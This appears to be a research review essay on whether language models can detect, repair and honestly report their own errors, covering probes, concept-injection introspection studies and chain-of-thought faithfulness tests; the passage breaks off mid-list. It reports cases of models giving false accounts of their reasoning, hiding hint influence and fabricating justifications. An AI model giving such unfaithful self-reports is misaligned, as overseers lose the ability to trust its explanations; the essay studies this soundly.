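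The comparison with the text is also weak evidence. The text classifier used TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones, so it can't multiply or detect that a week doesn't have 30 days. Anyone who reads the cow problem can find the error, so the classifier's failure doesn't show that errors are undetectable from the text. Even this crude method can match a probe when both compare solutions to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used 237 pairs of right and wrong solutions, cut off before either had stated an answer. A TF-IDF classifier picked the right one 76% of the time and a probe 71%.

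Yuan and colleagues' results also vary widely by model and sample. On the 100 training problems, the average AUROC ranged from 0.67 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.98 for Qwen2.5-72B. The 3B model's full-solution probe scored 0.95 on 200 problems but 0.80 on the sample of 89 used to test the first step. A probe trained on mathematics was barely better than chance on multiple-choice science questions (0.54 to 0.55), so it did not detect a general signal of error.

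The 72B model's score is hard to interpret because the model solved only 33% of the problems, compared with 53% for the 3B model. Larger models in this family are normally much better at mathematics, so something other than mathematical ability probably lowered its accuracy. The researchers limited solutions to 512 tokens in some runs and 1,024 in others. If the model often reached the limit before answering, the probe could have identified these solutions as wrong only because they were incomplete.

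"Conceals" is therefore too strong. A trained probe can extract more information from the 3B model's hidden states than its stated confidence conveys, but the data don't show that the process producing the confidence rating had access to the rest, let alone that the model withheld it. For factual questions, there may be little to withhold. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness over prompt features by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. The paper points out that a model's hidden states must encode its decisions, such as whether to refuse a question, but need not encode whether its answer is correct.

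### Comparing right and wrong versions of the same problem

Training a probe on two versions of the same problem can remove much of the effect of difficulty. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems of two to four steps, with earlier steps already filled in. Only one version of each problem contained a planted error. A probe could tell the versions apart almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98, and it still scored above 0.91 on types of error absent from its training. None of the ordinary models expressed any doubt in their answers. When asked for a confidence score, the models mostly gave extreme values, and answers with high and low scores were wrong about equally often.

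The same probe could detect from the hidden states that something earlier was wrong, but it could not predict whether the model would recover. Its AUROC for predicting whether a planted error would make the final answer wrong was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is about chance.

Goel and colleagues also used the probe to trigger repairs. Having the model redo the suspect step broke right answers almost as often as it fixed wrong ones. Generating several versions of the next step and keeping the one with the lowest error score worked better. On Llama-3.1-8B, this fixed four answers and broke none. The models answered only 23% to 31% of the problems correctly even without a planted error, so removing the error could not have helped much in most cases.

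Chen, Hu and Hong (2025) used a similar method on a larger scale in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained a probe on right and wrong next steps in the same solution, then used it to choose among candidate steps as the model reasoned. Average accuracy on five text datasets rose from 49.6% to 53.3% for the 7B version of Meta's Llama 2, and from 68.2% to 71.5% for the 70B version. Majority voting achieved most of this improvement without a probe. But in the comparison they highlight, on a set of arithmetic word problems, the 13B version scored 55.7% with the probe and 51.6% with a random choice among the candidates. The probe's average accuracy was also slightly higher than majority voting's for all three sizes of Llama 2, whereas Yuan and colleagues' probe did worse than majority voting. This may be because Chen and colleagues' training examples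 differed in whether a step was correct, not in how hard the problem was.

### Decoding the right sum from a wrong one

Arithmetic allows a more direct test, because researchers can train a probe to detect the right answer. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 2B additions such as 327 + 471 and examined the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its answer. They trained one probe to predict the first digit the model would write and another to predict the first digit of the true sum. Both were right more than 90% of the time, although the model got half of the sums wrong. If the two probes disagreed, the model was probably about to make a mistake.

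The second probe might have been computing the sum itself from the numbers in the question. To check, Sun and colleagues trained probes on an early layer. These could recover the two numbers being added, but probes could recover the true sum only from much later layers. They concluded that the later layers contain partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the probe can extract better than the model can.

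Error detectors trained on these isolated sums also worked on steps in GSM8K problems, with about 85% accuracy. Sun and colleagues used one to correct the model's working. It flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. After each flagged step, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the calculation. The two best messages fixed 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all the correct ones unchanged. A more forceful message fixed 16 and made one correct step wrong.

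The detector was accurate enough that very few requests to redo a step were mistaken. But the model usually got the step wrong again, even though its hidden states had contained information about the right sum the first time.

### An evaluation that comes after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues, in their work on Gemma 3 27B, use a distinction from research on human confidence to offer a possible explanation of why a model might detect an error in an answer it has just chosen. In a first-order account, a single signal determines both the answer and the confidence in it. If a model always writes its most probable answer, that signal always favours the answer it gave, so the model has no basis for judging another answer better. In a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the answer once it exists. For example, someone who blurts out "Sydney" as the capital of Australia may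 immediately recognise the mistake, even though Sydney was the first name to come to mind.

Kumaran and colleagues looked for this evaluation at the post-answer newline (PANL), the line break immediately after the answer in the prompt. A language model processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at this point can reflect the question and the answer but not the later request to check them. Their earlier paper, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), found that models gather information about confidence from the answer, store it at this position and retrieve it when asked for a rating.

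The results fit the second-order account. Among Gemma's wrong answers, the probability it had given to the words of the answer did not predict whether it would later judge the answer correct (AUROC 0.48). Its stated confidence was a better predictor (0.74), and a probe at the PANL was much better (0.96). Because the probe was predicting Gemma's verdict, its score is mostly evidence of information that Gemma *does* go on to state.

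Two other results come closer to showing repair without report. In the first, Gemma changed 856 wrong answers, and neither its confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which changes would succeed. All the behavioural measures combined scored 0.48, while the PANL probe scored 0.61, a real but modest improvement.

The probe did better, at 0.81 to 0.86, when Gemma corrected wrong answers that the researchers had supplied. But Gemma had answered most of those questions correctly itself, so the probe may largely have detected whether Gemma knew the answer. Kumaran and colleagues tried to account for such knowledge by sampling 20 answers to each question and counting how many were right. The PANL still improved their predictions of whether the second answer would be right, though only from 0.92 to 0.93.

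The second result concerns the roughly 330 wrong answers that Gemma endorsed and then changed anyway. The probe predicted which endorsed errors Gemma would change with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.56 for the behavioural measures. Those measures included how much more probable "Y" was than "N" in Gemma's verdict, so a graded verdict would not have revealed much more than the yes or no. This is the study's best evidence for information that affects what a model does with an error but does not appear in its report. Most of the changed answers were still wrong.

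Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the PANL influences the verdict. When they replaced the answer's input representation with an average, Gemma could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones, and its sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original hidden state at the PANL alone brought it back to 0.89. A probe could also predict the verdict from two later positions, one of them the next token, but restoring either had no effect, which shows that a model does not necessarily use all the information a probe can read.

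Disabling only the PANL did not impair the verdict, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. The experiments measured only how these interventions affected the verdict, so the link between the PANL and successful repair remains a correlation.

### Recognising a wrong solution without giving a verdict

A model might also register an error but fail to report it because it has not learned to give verdicts. *Can A Base LLM Verify Its Own Math?* (ICML 2026) tested this in base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

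In the study's first experiment, the researchers gave models correct solutions to hard competition problems and corrupted versions of them, and measured how probable each model then found a fixed final answer. The corrupted solutions still displayed the right final answer, so a model could copy it without using the reasoning. The corruption made almost no difference in any of the models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the researchers mistook this for a general limit on the models' ability to judge solutions. According to the companion paper, *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source*, a reviewer spotted the problem.

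The researchers then ran four new tests on 11 models and model versions. In one, they changed the final answer to match the corrupted reasoning. In another, they measured the probability the model assigned to each token, and on every problem the models assigned lower probability to the text at the point of the corruption. A third test asked for an explicit yes-or-no verdict on each solution. All the Qwen models and the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave different verdicts on right and wrong solutions, but the base versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 barely distinguished them.

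Five minutes of training on 1,000 example yes-or-no verdicts raised the difference between Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts on right and wrong solutions from zero to 2.67 on the study's scale. A model needs far more training than this to learn mathematics, so the training probably taught Llama to express a distinction it could already make.

The study calls this distinction perception, which may overstate it, because a wrong number can be improbable as a continuation of the text without the model representing it as false. Base models are also not designed to answer questions, and instruction training made the verdicts of a 7B model more than five times as informative. The result therefore explains little about why a modern chatbot would fail to report an error, but it does show that a model can fail to report one because of its training, even when the relevant information is present.

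### Why some signals support repair

An internal signal can help a model repair an error only if the signal carries information about that particular attempt and the model can produce a better one. Yuan and colleagues' probe carried limited information about individual attempts, since much of its accuracy came from differences between problems. Their models could also seldom fix a solution, even one marked wrong using the answer key. Sun and colleagues' signal was specific to the step, but Gemma 2 2B repaired only one in eight flagged steps.

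Both conditions were easier to meet in Phan and colleagues' experiments, where adding the critique vector helped models recover from planted errors. They calculated the vector from matched runs on the same problems and planted the errors in problems the models could usually solve. This may be why steering worked there and not for Yuan and colleagues, so the two papers do not really contradict each other. Steering that leaves accuracy unchanged could mean that the model does not use the signal, but it could equally mean that the model cannot produce a better answer.

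Reporting an error requires less than repairing it, because a model can flag a wrong answer without knowing the right one, but the error signal still has to reach the model's verdict. The PANL carries the signal to the verdict for many of Gemma's errors, and 1,000 examples were enough to make it reach Llama's judgments of corrupted solutions. But Gemma also endorses some answers and then changes them, which shows that the signal can fail to reach the verdict even when the change can be predicted from the model's hidden states.

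## Can a model's report draw on its own internal states?

A model's report of its own error is more useful than an outsider's guess only if the model has used information that outsiders lack. In some experiments, models reported a concept that researchers had inserted into their hidden states, although nothing in the text revealed it. But they missed most of the inserted concepts, and researchers disagree about whether the successes count as introspection, which means using access to one's own internal state to report on it. The experiments also provide only limited evidence about ordinary mistakes, because the researchers created the states themselves.

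### A correct sum with a false explanation

A model can get an answer right and still give a false account of how it got there. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model runs two calculations in parallel. One uses rough sizes and puts the total near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and finds that the total ends in 5. The model answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

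Schools teach addition by carrying the 1, so anyone could have written that explanation without looking inside the model. Claude probably learned to describe addition from human text, and learned its own method separately because it helped predict the right number. If the rough calculation had gone wrong, checking the "carry the 1" step would not have revealed the fault. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites this work as evidence that models can misdescribe their own calculations.

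People do something similar. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared articles of clothing laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the rightmost article about four times as often as the leftmost, but they said they had chosen it for its fabric and denied that position had mattered. In another experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked outside observers to guess what had influenced the participants' answers. The participants' own accounts were no more accurate than the observers' guesses. The two agreed with each other, but neither matched the real influences.

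In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about a model's internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. They tested models on their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The models could appear to introspect under a looser definition but did not meet this one. For example, a model may infer from its strange text that its temperature is high, but anyone else reading the text could do the same.

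*Looking Inward* (2024) trained one model on facts about its own behaviour and a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model then predicted its own answers to new questions better than the second did. But Lindsey describes later work which found that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that this could explain the first model's advantage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed. Even a model that can predict how it would answer a question can't necessarily say why an earlier answer was wrong.

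### Planting a concept and asking about it

If researchers know what is in a model's hidden states, they can check its reports against the facts. Lindsey arranged this by putting something there, a method called concept injection, which Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) likens to neurosurgery. It works as follows:

1. The researcher asks the model to "Tell me about" a word w, such as "dust", and records the hidden state h(w) just before the reply. Subtracting the average for other words gives a vector for the concept: v = h(w) − average h(other words).
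2. In a new conversation, the researcher explains that it is possible to inject "thoughts" into the model's mind, and that only some trials will contain one.
3. On injection trials, the researcher steers the model by adding a multiple of v to the hidden state at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.
4. The researcher asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
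5. Another model marks the reply. It counts a success only if the reply is coherent, says yes before mentioning the concept, and names the concept correctly.

The order in step 5 matters because the injection also makes the model more likely to talk about the concept. A model that has already written about dust could infer from its own text, as any reader could, that something was pushing it towards dust.

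Lindsey tested nine Claude models with 50 randomly chosen words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. With this prompt, they succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength Lindsey found, and they had no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Both models are more than a year old.

A correct report was therefore good evidence of an injection, but the lack of one was weak evidence that there had been no injection. If half of all trials contain an injection, so do 44% of the trials without a correct report (80 of every 180).

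Some of the failures resemble silent repair because the hidden state affected what the model wrote but not what it reported. After an injection of "ocean", a model said it detected no injected thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". In another case, a model said no, then wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes. Lindsey does not count this as introspection, because the model could have noticed the stray word in its own text.

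Lindsey also checked whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes. They did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose normal answer was no. Random vectors led to reports of an injection in only 9 of 100 trials, though they were stronger than the concept vectors.

For oversight, it matters whether a model will report something without being told in detail what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 replies showed signs that the model had recognised the concept.

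### Disowning a word the model did not choose

One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model recognises its own mistakes. It used prefilling, in which a user writes the start or all of a model's reply and the model continues as though the words were its own. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated word such as "bread" as its answer. In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had said the word on purpose or by accident. Models usually said it was an accident.

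A model could reread the conversation, notice that "bread" has nothing to do with the sentence, and disown the word on that basis alone. To find out whether the model also relied on its earlier hidden states, Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" while it processed the sentence, before the prefilled answer. Opus 4.1 then disowned the word less often, although the text of the conversation was the same. In some replies it made up a reason why "bread" had come to mind.

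Injecting the vector for a different word did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the prefilled answer. The model therefore seems to compare the prefilled answer with a record of what it had been about to say. This is evidence that the model has access to information that a reader of the conversation lacks. The effect was clearest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and several other models showed it more weakly.

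This comparison tests whether the model chose the word, not whether the word was right. When a model makes a natural mistake, such as multiplying a daily total by 30 to get a weekly one, the wrong number usually comes from its own calculation. The record of what it was about to write will then match what it wrote, and the comparison will show nothing unusual. This might help explain why *Self-Attribution Bias* found models most lenient towards actions they had just generated. It also means that a model may disown a planted error because it did not choose the words, which would tell us little about how it treats its own errors.

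### A signal that fades before the answer

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found signs that a model can detect an injected concept internally while answering that it detects nothing. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, so they could examine every layer. They fixed the text of a conversation's first exchange in advance and injected a concept only while the model processed that exchange. They then removed the injection and asked the model about it. The text was identical with and without an injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from hidden states left over from the first exchange.

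The researchers measured the probability of "yes" as the next word after "The answer is", rather than collecting replies. It was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so anyone reading the model's answers would have concluded that it noticed nothing. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how information from earlier text can reach later processing and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. If the document had only made the model more likely to say yes in general, we would expect the probability without an injection to be around a third.

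To find where the signal was lost, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which translates the hidden state at each layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. In the 64-layer model, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. In this respect the result resembles Gemma's endorsed errors, where information in the hidden states predicted a change of answer that the verdict did not.

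The hidden states also contained some information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. They measured this as mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the model's choice c from knowing the injected concept k:

I = H(c) − H(c | k),

where H is uncertainty in bits. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. At layer 62, the model reached 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 with it. It identified "programming" 99.7% of the time and "truth" 95.6%, but "cats" and "bread" less than 1%. The success with "programming" is less impressive than it looks, because across all nine concepts the model chose that answer 43% of the time.

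The effect of the document also varied between models. The table averages how often each model said yes after an injection and how often it said no without one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Model | No document | Document about introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

With the document, Llama answered yes on 97% of the trials without an injection. The smaller Qwen model, given no information about introspection, reached 84% when the researchers asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and added meaningless filler text. It did about equally well when they falsely told it that they had retrained it instead of changing its hidden states, so it could apparently detect an effect without identifying the cause.

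Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training may teach models to deny having unusual abilities, but they did not test this. As supporting evidence, they cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which found that some internal features in Google's Gemma 3 27B produce "no" by default, and that earlier features suppress them on detecting an injection. Removing the model's internal direction for refusing requests raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

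Much of that increase could come from a lower threshold for saying yes. The later pair of figures corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. At that sensitivity, a threshold strict enough to detect only 10.8% of injections would produce a false alarm about once in 1,000 trials, which would probably be measured as zero. In that case, Gemma could already tell the two kinds of trial apart, but its training had made it less likely to report the difference. Training does more than suppress reports, though, because the study also found that the ability was absent before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lindsey found the same with Claude.

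### Which internal states can a model put into words?

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Anthropic researchers asked more broadly which of a model's internal representations it can talk about. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with people, who can describe a plan to go shopping but not the brain activity that adjusts their posture as they read.

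They found these representations with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, it measures how a small change in the hidden state would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],  with t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying a hidden state by J_ℓ, and then by the matrix that turns the model's final hidden state into word scores, gives a list of words that the hidden state disposes the model to say. Averaging over many texts helps pick out concepts the model is generally ready to talk about, rather than ones that happen to affect the next word in a single text.

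Only a few of these word-related directions were strongly active at a time, and most of the model's internal features lay outside them. When the researchers suppressed these directions, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it did worse at more complex internal reasoning. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* concludes that models can report and reason with a small set of representations, while a much larger amount of their processing is automatic and cannot be reported.

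Some of the reportable content concerned errors and conflicts. The lens showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had registered a bug as it read some faulty code. When the researchers prefilled a reply that went against the model's preferences, the lens showed the word "BUT". But a model will not necessarily report every representation it could, and many of the words the lens revealed never appeared in the output.

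In a silent repair, the automatic processing might correct the error without producing anything the model can put into words, as may happen when Claude adds 36 and 59. Or the model might have a reportable representation of the error and not mention it. The words that matched Phan and colleagues' critique vector are some evidence of a reportable representation, but Phan and colleagues translated hidden states into words with a cruder method than the Jacobian lens. Applying the Jacobian lens to R1-32B as it silently replaces 6 with 7 would be a more direct test.

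The lens is approximate and finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. If it misses a correction, the model might still be able to report that correction as a phrase.

### Does detecting an injection count as introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that none of the evidence so far establishes introspection in a strong sense, which they think requires both privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that the report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. Second-order computation means that the model forms a representation about another of its representations, such as "I guessed that answer", and bases the report on it.

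A report that depends on hidden states is not necessarily introspective, because everything a model writes depends on them. A model uses its hidden states to label a film review as negative, but nobody would call that introspection. Singh and colleagues also imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a hidden state get too large. Its reports would be accurate, but it would not be monitoring anything in the sense they mean. An overseer may not care about that distinction, but the rule would detect only disturbances that produce large numbers, and there is no reason to expect a wrong answer to do that.

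Some apparent successes don't meet the first condition. In one kind of experiment, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's hidden states, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new sentences. Llama-3.1-8B does this well. But when Singh and colleagues based the labels on an arbitrary internal direction unrelated to meaning, its accuracy fell to nearly what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

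In another experiment, models predicted how strongly they would hold to a known fact, such as the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make the same prediction from only the representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before the model had processed them. On one measure, the classifier was right 57% of the time and Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time. A model asked whether it has made a mistake could likewise be judging how hard the question looks, as some error probes seem to do.

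Concept injection meets the first condition, because the injection does not appear in the text. Singh and colleagues object that a model might detect only that something is unusual. To test this, they added "gaslight" trials, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without injecting anything. When the only possible answers were "injected thought" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result but also often labelled gaslight trials as injections. When they added a third option, for manipulation through the text, the models still could not reliably tell the two kinds apart.

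*Introspection or entropy?* raises the related doubt that an injection may distort a model's output without the model noticing. It compares how injections affect answers to the introspection question with how they affect answers to unrelated factual questions, and concludes that current open models do not show introspection.

The proponents concede part of this. Lindsey had already suggested that a detector of unusual states might explain the results, and acknowledged that the experiments did not directly show that models represent their own states. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that they have not shown second-order monitoring either, and claim only that the model can report interventions. But they argue that a model with only a general sense of something unusual could not identify which of nine concepts someone had injected. They also point out that text changes hidden states, so a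 model that confuses text with injection may have access to its states without knowing what changed them.

The point about the nine concepts is only a partial answer. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that such a result shows that the injected concept is still affecting the model, not that the model has recognised it, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. Their point about text is stronger. A person who feels anxious without knowing whether the cause is coffee or an exam still has access to the anxiety. A model that could report only that something was wrong would still be useful for oversight, though any account it gave of the cause would need independent checking.

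### A year of attempts to explain the results

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews a year of work on concept injection and repeats existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller tested whether the results could be explained without introspection, and whether models answer no because they describe themselves as AI systems without mental states. Shiller calls the findings "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection in open models.

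This conclusion depends partly on one's prior assumptions. Shiller assumes that current training methods are unlikely to produce introspection, so a simpler explanation that fits most of the data weakens the case for it. Someone who thought introspection helped models predict text or resist prefilled replies might draw a weaker conclusion from the same results. Shiller also notes that only the leading companies can examine the hidden states of the most plausible candidates, and argues that researchers with this access now have to show that their models are different.

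*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) makes the most positive claim about frontier models. It introduces a set of tests called Introspect-Bench and reports that these models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would respond in a given situation. But a model that did well on one task did not necessarily do well on another, so success on these tests would not show that a model can report its errors.

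Models can also be wrong about much simpler facts about themselves. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the background instructions that normally include this information. They identified their family but not their version. Recent models also underestimated their own abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on a capability index. They barely revised their estimates after testing themselves with code and searching the web.

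Variengien describes these as quick results and suspects that models base their picture of themselves more on what people wrote about earlier models than on their own behaviour. A model could be unable to identify its own version and still have access to a current hidden state. But a model that misjudges its general ability may also misjudge how likely it is to be wrong.

### Changing what a model says without changing what it does

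Even when a model's report about itself is accurate, the report and the behaviour it describes may have different internal causes. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* by steering four open models. They measured how much risk each model took in two tasks and how it described its attitude to risk in two questionnaires. They ran the tasks and questionnaires in separate conversations so a model's answers in one could not influence the other.

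One study compared several kinds of steering vectors with random vectors. Vectors built from descriptions of personality traits had a larger effect than random ones in 31 of 40 tests of what the models said about themselves, but in none of the 40 tests of their behaviour. Vectors built from the models' own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests, but left the questionnaire answers within the range produced by random vectors.

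Vectors built from task-specific instructions changed both, but mostly through wording. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed 12 directions linked to superficial cues, such as words for quantities, these vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, while vectors built from the models' own choices kept 74%.

The researchers then combined one vector that changed behaviour with one that changed self-description. When both vectors pushed towards more risk, or both towards less, the models' self-descriptions and behaviour shifted in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-description vector, the two shifted in opposite directions in 77% of cases, and in at least 69% for every model. The researchers could therefore make a model describe itself as cautious while it took more risks.

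The experiment shows that agreement between a model's words and actions is weak evidence that one internal state produces both. But a questionnaire about risk is not a report of a particular error, and a model that researchers can push into contradicting itself may still be consistent in ordinary use. A similar separation between reporting and acting could explain why Phan and colleagues' critique vector helped models recover from planted errors more than it helped them locate errors in other solutions, though the two tests differ in too many ways for a firm comparison. A fairer comparison would steer a model as it corrects its own errors, and measure how many it fixes and how many it reports when asked.

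## Does the written reasoning show what the model does not report?

A model's chain of thought can reveal mistakes that the model never reports, because a reader can check every step the model writes down. In the duck problem, for example, a reader could find R1-32B's false sum in its written reasoning. An overseer who reads the reasoning therefore relies less on the model to report its own mistakes. But some influences on an answer never appear in the reasoning, and the newest models can work out much more without writing down the steps.

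The chain of thought is, in effect, an unprompted report. Its value depends on its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what produced the answer.

### Testing faithfulness with hints

Nobody can yet read a model's whole computation and compare it with the text. Researchers instead add something to the prompt, see whether it changes the answer, and look for any mention of it in the reasoning. A typical test has three steps:

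1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, a₀.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favours a different option h, such as "the answer is C", and record the new answer, a₁.
3. If the model has switched to h, check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The admission rate is then

Pr(reasoning acknowledges the hint | a₀ ≠ h and a₁ = h).

The condition after the bar excludes cases in which the model ignored the hint and had nothing to admit, but it still includes some accidental switches. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 45 questions, 40 times because of the hint and 5 times because it was unsure and happened to choose differently. If it acknowledges the hint in 20 of the 40 switches the hint caused, the measured rate is 44%, but the true rate is 50%.

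Barez and colleagues describe an early test of this kind by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), who reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often then chose the option in that position. When that option was wrong, the models still argued for it in detail, without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

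In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues inserted errors into a model's reasoning instead of altering the prompt. If the model still reaches the right answer after a false step, it did not need the original step. They found that some of the written reasoning had not determined the answer. This is a different problem from the one Turpin and colleagues had found, where the text left out causes of the answer.

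Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the hint test to reasoning models in 2025. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in most cases. Both models are old as of late 2026, so current models may have different rates.

The reasoning can also misrepresent a calculation. Barez and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that gave a cosine as 0.8 and arrived at 4. The researchers traced its internal computation and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, picking 0.8 because it would give 4. A reader who checked the cosine could find that 0.8 was unsupported, but would probably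 take it for an arithmetic mistake.

Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's caution that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. One reason to agree is that reasoning can omit an influence and still describe the rest of the process correctly. A student who glimpses a classmate's answer, works through the problem and gets the same result might write down only the working. That working is real, but the glimpse may have decided which answer the student would accept. An admission rate of 25% therefore shows that a reader can't rule out an influence just because the reasoning doesn't mention it, but not that three-quarters of the reasoning is false.

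### Contradictions without a planted hint

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for influences that models leave unmentioned when they answer ordinary questions. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions. The questions in each pair differed only in the order of the things compared, so the correct answer to one was yes and to the other no. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river.

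When asked whether India is south of Argentina, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. One response gave the reason that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern. But when asked whether Argentina is south of India, the model also answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. One of those responses gave the reason that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Each response looks plausible alone, so a reader would have to see both to notice the problem.

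Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no across similar questions, and its errors matched that lean. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. Reasoning models had much lower rates, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly with a much longer budget, because it made up reasons for a yes or no on some questions that it had declined to answer with the short budget.

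The 0.04% figure doesn't conflict with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's low rate of mentioning hints in the hint test. The figure is a share of all question pairs, and on most of them the model may have had no strong bias toward a particular answer. The hint test counts only cases in which a hint had already changed the model's answer. Claude may therefore rarely follow a hidden bias on ordinary questions and still rarely mention a hint that changed its answer.

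The contradictions could also arise because different wording leads a model to recall different facts, in which case its reasoning would accurately reflect what it recalled, even if the facts were wrong. Models did sometimes cite different release dates for the same film, depending on the question. Arcuschin and colleagues think it more likely that the models were already biased towards an answer and produced reasoning to support it. Their evidence includes probes that could detect some of the bias in the hidden states before the reasoning began, though this doesn't show that the models used it.

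A second experiment bears more directly on self-report. On hard mathematics problems, models sometimes used plainly illogical steps to jump to a correct answer and presented the result as proved. They did not acknowledge the jump, but when Arcuschin and colleagues showed them the step in a separate run, the models classified it as illogical. In these cases, an overseer could have got the model to flag the step by asking about it afterwards. We can't tell from the paper how often that would work, because Arcuschin and colleagues made this later classification part of their definition of an unfaithful shortcut, so they would not have counted a bad step that the model defended.

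### Is incomplete reasoning still useful?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought does not adequately explain a model's answer without further checks. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation and illustrate them with a right triangle whose sides are 5 cm, 12 cm and 13 cm, so its perimeter is 30 cm.

- **Causal relevance:** the written steps make a difference to the answer. If you can replace a step with its opposite and the answer stays the same, the step is irrelevant.
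- **Causal dependence:** the answer comes from the written steps. If the prompt contains the false sum 5 + 12 + 13 = 32 and the model copies the 32 without mentioning where it came from, its written steps are not the real reason for its answer.
- **Completeness:** the reasoning includes every critical cause of the answer, though not every internal calculation.
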